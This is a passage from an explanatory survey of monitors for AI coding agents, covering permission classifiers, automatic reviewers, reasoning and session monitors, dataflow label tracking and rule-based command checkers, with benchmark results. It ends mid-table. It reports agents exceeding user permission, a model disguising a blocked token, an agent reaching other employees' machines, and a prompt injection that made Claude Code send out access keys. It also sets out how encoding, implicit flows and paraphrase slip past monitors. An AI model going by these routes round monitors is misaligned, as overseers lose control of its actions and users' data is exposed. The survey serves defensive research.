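Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Ninety-three of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The published totals imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits of this kind that exceeded the user's permission. Agents often made such edits because the command-line tool they expected was missing and changing a file that records the system's state had the same effect. On the clean-up of build files, where this happened most, the miss rate was 92.9%.

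Even among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. It apparently responded more to how drastic an action looked than to whether the user had allowed it. Overall, the miss rate fell from 94.4% for actions on a single object to 77.6% for actions with the widest reach, while the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

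Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads and do not consider the results contradictory. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other so that an agent could overstep by choosing one wrong object. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and people checked its labels. Such a test can count small oversteps that a user might never have noticed.

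The 81% shows that the weakness in judging consent found in Anthropic's own results becomes severe when requests are vague. It is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The test predates the changes made after Apollo's attacks, though most of those changes concerned data leaks and destructive commands rather than vague permission.

### When the command does not reveal its effect

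Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent runs a standard command, and a file in the project determines what that command deletes. In one project the command deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code as well. A monitor that receives only the request and the command cannot tell the two projects apart.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks of this kind, in which a tool that the user asks for also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. With auto mode running, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which carelessly following an ordinary development request causes harm. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's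 model as the agent, so the results test auto mode's rules and inputs more than Anthropic's own models.

A better model would not solve this problem, because the necessary information is missing. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a standard result from statistics to calculate the best score that any monitor can reach with a given input. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases blocked and the share of harmless cases allowed. If TV is the total variation distance between harmful and harmless inputs, which runs from 0 when the two look identical to 1 when they never overlap, then

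balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Suppose an outside address appears in 30% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is 0.2, so no monitor can score above 60%. A monitor can reach that score by blocking every session with an outside address, which catches 30% of harmful sessions and allows 90% of harmless ones, an average of 60%. If the sessions differ only in a file hidden from the monitor, the distance is 0 and no monitor can score above 50%, the same as guessing.

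One safety model that Wu and colleagues tested, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of the harmless twins, for a score of exactly 50%. Their own system, Caper, runs each command first in a sealed copy of the project and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier copy. They also varied what the approving model received:

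| Input to the approving model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Only the observed effects reduced both missed harm and false alarms. Without them, extra context mostly made the model block more actions, both harmful and harmless. Having a model predict the effects prevented harm just as well but did not reduce false alarms, because the model remained uncertain about both twins.

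The monitor in the last row did better without the user's request, but no user in these tasks wanted the protected file deleted, so it could not block a deletion the user wanted. Where users do ask for deletions, such a monitor would probably block them, as Anthropic's version with only tool calls did. Running a command in advance cannot undo effects outside the sealed copy, so Caper switches off the network. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs.

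Monitors can also fail to use information they have, though a better prompt can help. Xu gave nine older models sessions in which a service had returned another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A perfect score was possible, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a comparison of instructions, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

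### Codex and its automatic reviewer

Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent works under the same file and network limits whether a person or a model reviews its requests to exceed them. The model reviewer, a separate Codex agent, considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting as the reviewer. They found that more capable models were better at recognising both risk and intent, so a higher setting might improve the reviewer's decisions.

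The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. Users sometimes approve dangerous requests, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct, and the remaining 0.9% only approximates the false-positive rate. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode caught 83% of real overeager actions, but the interval around that estimate reaches about 91%, so the two results do not establish that either system is better. On MonitoringBench, a benchmark of harmful sessions, the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the hard cases.

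Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare how well different agents and their reviewers resist planted instructions, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Most of that difference came from the agents. Without a reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without the reviewer, so adding it prevented about two-thirds of them. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

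Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on the reviewer to stop a model that is hiding its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions. In their tests, the reviewer also sometimes approved commands after being misled.

### Whether to read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic leaves the agent's reasoning out of auto mode's input, but OpenAI found that this reasoning is often a monitor's best evidence. OpenAI compared monitors across 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that read only actions and final answers. Monitors also gained more from extra thinking time when they could read the agent's reasoning.

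*Monitoring Monitorability* scores each monitor by multiplying its true-positive rate by its true-negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the relevant cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The two companies' monitors mostly had to judge different things. In many of OpenAI's evaluations, the monitor had to determine something about how the model reached its answer, such as whether it had used a planted hint, and the answer itself may not show this. Auto mode has to determine what an action would do and whether the user allowed it, and the agent's own account of this may be biased.

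A monitor that doesn't see an agent's reasoning can miss an admission in it. OpenAI's model openly explained that it was disguising the blocked token, but auto mode's classifier would not have received that explanation. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A check on actions can stop a model that conceals its reasoning, and a check on reasoning can expose a bad aim behind harmless-looking actions. Running them separately also keeps a persuasive excuse from influencing the check on actions.

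An agent's reasoning helps a monitor only if it contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can follow. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the reasoning need not be complete. For example, a model may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the rest. Questioning the agent afterwards can give the monitor more evidence. OpenAI found that this helped, but less when the monitor received only the agent's answers without the reasoning behind them.

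### Monitoring a whole session

Auto mode and Codex's reviewer judge one action at a time, using some of the session's history. OpenAI concluded from the token incident and others like it that judging single actions this way is not enough for agents that work for hours or days. Its trajectory monitor searches the whole session for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

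OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved and rerunning them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the recall or the false-positive rate, but it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

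The replay is weak evidence for other reasons too. The model did not always repeat the original misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and its account does not separate the effect of that training from the monitor's.

The severity ratings are also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the agent logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both cases did little damage, partly by luck. Ratings based on what the agent attempted would probably have been higher.

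Published tests of how session length affects monitors give mixed results. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM monitor on artificial coding sessions in which the agent begins to misbehave at a known step. Among the sessions in which the monitor raised an alarm, the first alarm came at that step or within the next three in 71% of sessions with 3 to 8 steps and 47% of those with 15 to 20. Some of this decline is probably due to the measure itself, since a longer session has more steps at which an alarm can come too early or too late.

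Xu tested monitors that had to compare two runs of the same request, in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. As the sessions grew longer, two of the seven models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, and the other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short sessions did not predict which models would lose accuracy. The task was narrow and the models are no longer current, but a developer who tests a monitor only on short sessions could easily miss this kind of drop.

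Giving a monitor more history does not necessarily help. In another experiment by Felicia and colleagues, recall was 58% when the monitor received only the current step, 62% with the five preceding steps and 60% with the whole session. Chance could explain some of these small differences. The sessions were at most 20 steps long, so the experiment does not show how much history a monitor needs when an agent works for days.

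How the history is presented to a monitor may matter as much as how much of it the monitor sees. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to read records of real coding sessions and find decisions that the user should check. The researchers knew from the user's later complaint which decision had mattered, but removed that complaint from the record. Given the raw record, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for identifying the decision. Software that used no language model then grouped the record by task, linking each request to the agent's actions and its reply. Seven of the eight models improved, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.38 to 0.48, but the best score was still only 0.52.

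## How dataflow monitors follow data to its destination

Claude Code's classifier often cannot determine where a detail in a tool call came from. A dataflow monitor records each origin by labelling data when it arrives and copying the label to anything the agent makes from it.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

Most of these systems use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. A page from the open web is public and untrusted, while an entry in a company database is usually secret and trusted.

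If an agent combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result carries their combined label:

L(out) = L(a) ⊔ L(b)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Public data joined with secret data is secret, and trusted data joined with untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the readers on both lists.

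Suppose an agent has to summarise a confidential customer record and a delivery schedule, and then email the summary. The record contains the card number from the earlier example:

| Step | Number as written | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer record | 582148 | Asha, Ben, Chloe |
| Read the delivery schedule | (none) | Ben, Chloe, Dan |
| Write a summary of both | 582148 | Ben, Chloe |
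| Rewrite the summary | five eight two one four eight | Ben, Chloe |
| Put the summary in an email | five eight two one four eight | Ben, Chloe |

The email tool is a sink, and its policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. The policy allows an email to Ben but blocks one to Dan or to an outside address. A rule that looks for six digits would have missed the number after the summary was rewritten. The monitor catches it because the rewritten summary was made from the first one and inherits its label. Translating or encoding the text would not remove the label, nor would splitting the number between two emails, since each half inherits it. Document fingerprints tolerate only limited editing because they compare text.

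A record also keeps its label after encryption, even though the encrypted version may be safe to send. When it is safe, someone has to approve a less restrictive label, a step security researchers call declassification.

Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind these rules in 1976. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the foundations of current work on tracing agents' actions. TaintDroid applied the idea to smartphones in 2010, following private data through apps as they ran. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such trackers rely on the predictable way a program moves values between memory locations. This works well for copied data but leaves some gaps that carry over to agents.

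### Influence without copying

A program can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose an agent reads a medical record and sends one of two standard letters, depending on the diagnosis. Both letters are public, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the diagnosis by seeing which letter arrives. Researchers call this an implicit flow, unlike an explicit flow, which moves the content itself. One choice between two actions reveals at most one bit of information. Twenty such choices allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, enough to convey any six-digit number.

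A monitor could block implicit flows by treating everything that follows a secret-dependent decision as secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because once an agent had called any tool that might read a secret, it could no longer use a tool that might write somewhere public. They instead use a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers copied content but not what an observer can infer from the agent's sequence of actions. TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise.

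*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a theoretical study of information flow in agents, points out that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and decisions are interchangeable, and that decisions can then leak data efficiently. Explicit secrecy is probably enough to stop accidental leaks and most planted instructions, which tend to copy the data they leak. It protects less well against a model that is deliberately trying to leak information.

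### Steps outside the tracked system

The rule for combining labels works only if the monitor tracks every step. If the agent saves the card number to a file and another program reads it back, the label disappears unless the monitor has also attached it to the file. Costa and colleagues therefore specify what each tool may read and write. The monitor labels a tool's result by combining the labels of the tool's arguments and of everything the tool may have read.

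Such a list is easy to write for a calendar tool. Writing one for a shell is much harder, because one command can read almost any file the agent can reach. A cautious list would label nearly every result secret, while a shorter one would leave some secrets unlabeled. This is a problem for coding agents, which do much of their work in a shell.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, sets out the requirements for labels to provide protection. The labels, the software that passes them on and the component that enforces the policy must all be correct, and the agent must not be able to tamper with them. The enforcing component must also check every security-relevant action.

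The paper describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read access keys and send them out through an ordinary network utility. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but mistakenly allowed this one without approval. A dataflow monitor could fail in the same way if its developers left the utility off their list of sinks.

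### A language model in the middle

In an ordinary program, a tracker can tell that a line of code adds x to y and does not use z. A language model processes its whole context together, so any word it writes may depend on any word it has read. To be safe, the tracker must assume that everything the model writes depends on everything in its context. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, the tracker must therefore treat all the agent's later actions as untrusted.

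Costa and colleagues measured how this assumption affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They ran a basic GPT-4o agent with cautious labels and refused any action that broke the policy. Without any attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

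This is label creep, and it can get worse when several agents work together. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced secret data, and any agent that received some of it kept the secret label for the rest of the task. The researchers counted the calls that introduced secret data or ran under a secret label, because a policy might block them.

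With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls that a policy might block by about five percentage points, compared with direct messages between agents. Labels spread less in larger teams, but n agents can have up to n(n − 1)/2 direct links to monitor, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement prevented label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a way to declassify data. The simulation contained no language model and did not measure how many tasks failed.

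Some researchers try to pass on only the labels of inputs that affected the output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds a small part of the context sufficient to produce a similar response. The model then answers again using only that part, so its new answer can carry a less restrictive label.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. On AgentDojo, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the best competing method, and had misses in 3.9% of episodes. Such estimates make a monitor more practical, but the monitor can no longer guarantee that a label stays on everything made from secret data.

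### CaMeL and FIDES

Another approach is to keep untrusted data away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. A planner model receives the user's request and calls the tools. The software stores untrusted tool results in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names. A second, quarantined model can read their contents but cannot call any tools.

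Debenedetti and colleagues built on this pattern in CaMeL (2025), in which the planner writes its plan as code. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the plan is to read three emails and send them, whatever they contain. An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step, because it never reaches the planner.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's main restriction, which is that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return while the agent is working. The agent could therefore forward a to-do list but not carry out the tasks on it, because it would have to read the list to know which tools to call.

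FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, relaxes this restriction. It hides a tool result only if adding it to the planner's context would make the context's label stricter. The planner can also read a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block some of its later actions.

A cheaper option is to ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar:

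1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their contents in variables.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no to whether one contains a meeting request.
3. The planner reads this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

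FIDES adds an answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. When the planner learns only a yes or no from the emails, an attacker could still make the agent create a false meeting, but could not turn the task into a bank transfer.

### What FIDES guarantees

If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES blocks any consequential action that the planner chose under the influence of untrusted data. The only exception is influence through restricted answers that the policy accepts. Costa and colleagues tested this by pairing AgentDojo's user tasks with planted attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either.

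AgentDojo's scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them and disagreed. Across the agents they tested, some of the disputed attacks had only led the agent to attempt a call that was blocked, and others had changed the agent's text but not its actions. One told the agent to recommend a particular place to visit. The guarantee does not cover misleading text of this kind.

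Labelling was also easier in the test than it would be in practice, where nobody knows in advance which fields an attacker will use. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right, but it does not show how often people would label data correctly.

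The policies also reflect the attacks that FIDES was designed to stop. For email and several similar tools, the policy checks whether all the recipients may read the content. Even if some may not, the message still goes out as long as the planner chose to send it while its context was trusted, because Costa and colleagues assume that such a disclosure is intentional.

This is reasonable if the only threat is planted instructions, but it would not stop an overeager agent. If the monitor labeled the developer's configuration file in the payment example as secret and trusted, such a policy would let the agent push the live key to a public repository. FIDES also supports a stricter policy that requires both permitted readers and a trusted context. That policy would block the push, but it would also block any disclosure the user had requested to someone outside the permitted readers.

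### Task success and overhead

FIDES completes more tasks than a basic agent under the same sort of checks, but far fewer than an agent without any. Costa and colleagues obtained these completion rates with OpenAI's o1 model and no attacks:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
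| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

With the older GPT-4o, FIDES averaged only 50%, partly because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some failures would remain because some tasks conflict with the policy. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

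Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, report that task completion on AgentDojo fell by up to 30% in studies of CaMeL and FIDES. They also report that such systems use more tokens than defences that rely on a model's judgement. Costa and colleagues did not measure FIDES's overhead or optimise its design for speed, but they expect each question to the quarantined model to add time and tokens.

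Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates alone is unfair to dataflow monitors. An agent normally has to ask a person before each consequential action, but with a dataflow monitor it needs to ask only when an action might break the policy. On AgentDojo, basic dataflow tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

The agent Prudentia gives its planner the policies and lets it ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. But endorsement makes everything in the email trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked, and people who approve nearly every prompt may not read the email carefully.

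Developers can already try this approach in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The framework includes FIDES as an experimental feature that checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs (Microsoft, 2026).

### Reconstructing the flow afterwards

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, examines a session after it has finished and tries to work out which sources influenced which sinks. This is too late to block an action, but it avoids label creep because NeuroTaint looks for evidence of influence instead of assuming it.

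NeuroTaint records the session as a graph. Each node is a tool call, and the links between nodes carry labels that identify the data's original source. NeuroTaint also saves these labels with anything the agent stores in long-term memory. If the agent stores a confidential forecast on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, the graph still connects the report to the original document.

For each sink, NeuroTaint first compares the outgoing content with every source that leads to it. It starts with the cheapest test, which looks for a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source text when the agent read it. It then looks for shared strings, using the score

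s = length of longest common sequence ÷ length of shorter text

A score of 0.15 is enough, so a 200-character message needs to share a sequence of 30 characters with a longer web page. Finally, a small language model converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and NeuroTaint measures how similar the lists are. It repeats this comparison on short passages, because comparing whole texts can miss one relevant paragraph in a long page.

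If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that a search found nothing, and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow. The model's judgment is a prediction and may be wrong. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss cases where two sources each gave the agent enough reason to act.

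Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half with a real flow and half without. NeuroTaint reached a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, compared with 0.505 and 0.540 for FIDES. It took an average of 0.25 seconds per run. Recall varied with the kind of evidence needed:

| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
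| Exact marker | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Shared strings | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| A passage from a long source | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| A changed decision | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

The comparison with FIDES needs considerable caution because FIDES is designed to enforce a policy, not to determine whether information actually flowed. It treats any path from a source to a sink as a reason for concern, which is sensible for prevention but produces false alarms on this test. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it was not connected to them properly. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, and its recall in the other 16 was 67.5%.

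NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where no data flowed but the agent's output happened to be on the same topic as the source. It raised only two other false alarms. An agent that researches one subject all day would produce many such coincidences. Even at NeuroTaint's overall false-positive rate of 8% on the benchmark, precision would fall to about 11% if only one scenario in 100 contained a real flow.

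NeuroTaint normally requires a score of at least 0.60 for similarity in meaning, but Cai and colleagues report using 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If that term refers to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the higher threshold made NeuroTaint less likely to raise false alarms in the cases used to measure them.

Recall also fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. These models may have refused to act before any data reached the sink, and the benchmark would still count those flows as missed because it labels each scenario by what it was designed to cause. The lower recall therefore does not necessarily mean that NeuroTaint missed more actual flows.

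Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves because they knew of none that labels flows from source to sink. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain of origins in an agent's work. On two established benchmarks that label unsafe actions rather than flows, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost identically.

The most important limitation for disguised data is that Cai and colleagues excluded hidden encodings from their threat model. The string and meaning tests both compare content, so an encoded access key might match neither. The test of the agent's decision could still find the connection, because an agent that had never read the key could not have sent it. The study does not establish whether this works. FIDES does not have this problem with explicit flows, because the label stays on the data whatever form it takes.

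### Labels with a separate model as checker

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which protects personal records held by an agent that acts as someone's assistant. Each record carries a label that identifies its owner, and once the agent has read a record, FlowSeal treats anything the agent writes as potentially derived from it. FlowSeal uses these cautious labels to decide when to check a message, and a language model to decide whether to release it.

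Software outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks those to recipients on a forbidden list. For other recipients, it sends the proposed message and the relevant protected records to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model does not receive the conversation, so a persuasive request to the agent cannot influence it directly.

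Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal with requests that looked like ordinary office work but were designed to extract private information. Three new kinds of attack extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence relied on instructions to the agent. FlowSeal reduced this to between 0.5% and 2.3%, and its highest leak rate across all the attacks was 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences.

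The researchers also disabled parts of FlowSeal and repeated one of the attacks:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

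With cautious labels and no checker to release harmless messages, the agent completed no tasks. This is the most extreme form of label creep, but the test setup made it worse because every recipient counted as unknown and the owner ignored all requests for permission. Adding the checker restored nearly all the lost usefulness.

In the last row, removing the guidance raised leaks from 0.5% to 8.8%. This is harder to reconcile with the design, because Shim and colleagues describe the guidance as not critical for security, since the interception should work even if the agent ignores it. The checker evidently lets some private information through when the agent tries to send it more often.

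Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal keeps private data from unauthorised recipients unless its checker, the model that decides whether to override the data's privacy label, wrongly approves the release. They report that the checker fails mainly on paraphrases, so rewriting the data can mislead the checker even though it cannot remove the label.

Shim and colleagues did not experimentally compare FlowSeal with FIDES. They state that a language model enforces all of FIDES's policies, but in the design by Costa and colleagues, ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection, so the two systems address largely different attacks.

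In a small test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks extracted 34.7% of sensitive items from an agent whose defence only gave it advice, and none from an agent protected by FlowSeal. The test counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word, so it would have missed any facts the agent had reworded.

Agents with FlowSeal also often fail to share information when they should. In another experiment, the owner agreed to every request for permission, so the agent should have shared the records. Agents with FlowSeal shared them 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with the other defences, mostly because the agents with FlowSeal asked for permission less often.

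## Rules and language models tested on the same material

Most published detection rates come from tests of one kind of detector on material chosen for it. A scanner's recall on code repositories cannot be compared with an LLM monitor's recall on overeager actions, because neither detector was run on the other's material. In 2026, a few studies tested rules and language models on the same commands, scripts or documents.

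The most detailed comparison evaluates CARE, the shell-command checker with bounded normalisation. Liu and colleagues compared it with nine other detectors, including a set of regular expressions and a language model acting as a judge. The detectors had to judge the command without the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning, although CARE could also look up where a file path led. This makes the comparison fairer than most, but it means an LLM monitor lacks the information it needs to judge whether the user wanted the action.

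### The three stages of CARE

CARE first normalises the command in a single pass of fixed rewrites, without running any of it. It keeps the original text alongside the new version so that later rules can match either.

It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. The first depends on what the command does, according to a list of about 250 command names sorted into classes that range from harmless reading to outright destruction. The second depends on the files involved. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.1 and writing to it scores 0.7, while any access to a file of secrets scores at least 0.85. The third comes from 139 patterns of known dangerous commands, and the fourth from the command's structure, such as whether it passes text to another program to run. CARE combines them as

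score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

It allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. In one of the paper's examples, a developer's agent copies a finished build to another server. This scores 0.40 for action and 0.75 for pattern, since a thief might copy files out the same way. After weighting, these scores contribute 0.12 and 0.225, for a total of 0.345, which is just below the threshold for blocking.

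Commands with intermediate scores go to the third stage. There, CARE blocks a command immediately if any one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise it asks the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B whether the command is dangerous, and gives it the scores and the names of the rules that matched. The model is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt, but it allowed the copy to the server.

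### Results on 549 commands

The main test contains 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. Most of the dangerous ones come from two public collections of simulated attacks, and most of the safe ones from a collection that pairs commands with plain-English descriptions. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands and kept close variants of a command from appearing in both sets.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
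|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular expressions | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| LLM judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian (safety model) | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE, all three stages | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

The regular expressions did badly partly because there were only 22 of them, written for the most serious kinds of deletion and leak. OpenClaw4Layer, a rule-based checker that the researchers rebuilt from its published description, caught more than three times as many dangerous commands at nearly the same speed. CARE's rules had higher recall and fewer false alarms than the LLM judge. The table as a whole therefore does not show that language models are much better than rules at finding dangerous commands, although the first and third rows alone would suggest it.

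CARE's rules score what a command does as well as matching strings. Recall fell further without these scores (to 42.3%) than without the 139 patterns (to 60.9%). SAFE, an early virus detector, similarly labelled each step of a program by its effect.

The test probably overstates CARE's performance somewhat. Of CARE's 139 patterns, 92 come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and 137 of the 220 dangerous commands in the test come from a test suite organised around the same catalogue. Liu and colleagues tried to limit the overlap but acknowledge that some may remain.

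The LLM judge was one fairly small model that had to answer in a single word with no room to reason, so it is a narrow sample of what language models can do. With a more general prompt, the same model's recall was 63.2% and its false-positive rate was 17.0%. Recall varied far more among three ready-made safety models, from 30.0% to 82.3%, but companies built them mainly to assess conversations, not shell commands. The test included no large model that could reason before answering, as auto mode's classifier does.

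CARE's own use of the model made little difference here. The rules put 117 commands in the middle band and blocked 94 of them on strong evidence. The model reviewed the other 23 and released three, all harmless file copies, which reduced false alarms from six to three. If the model stage made no real difference, the probability that all three changes would be in the same direction is 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, so this could easily be chance. The model could not raise recall, because it reviewed only commands that the rules had already stopped.

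The choice of threshold mattered much more. Lowering the bottom threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the recall of CARE's rules from 75.9% to 96.8%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 23.1%. This happened because a command whose name is not on CARE's list scores 0.35 for action, which adds 0.105 to the total. At the lower threshold, CARE therefore flags every command it does not recognise.

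False alarms also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. On 300 ordinary shell tasks, the LLM judge blocked 44 commands and CARE blocked one. The agent solved 57.3% of the tasks without a detector, 57.0% with CARE and 50.0% with the judge.

### Disguised commands

For a separate test, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 dangerous commands in five ways each and mixed the 250 results with 250 safe commands:

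| Detector | Recall, main test | Recall, disguised commands | False-positive rate, main test | False-positive rate, disguise test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
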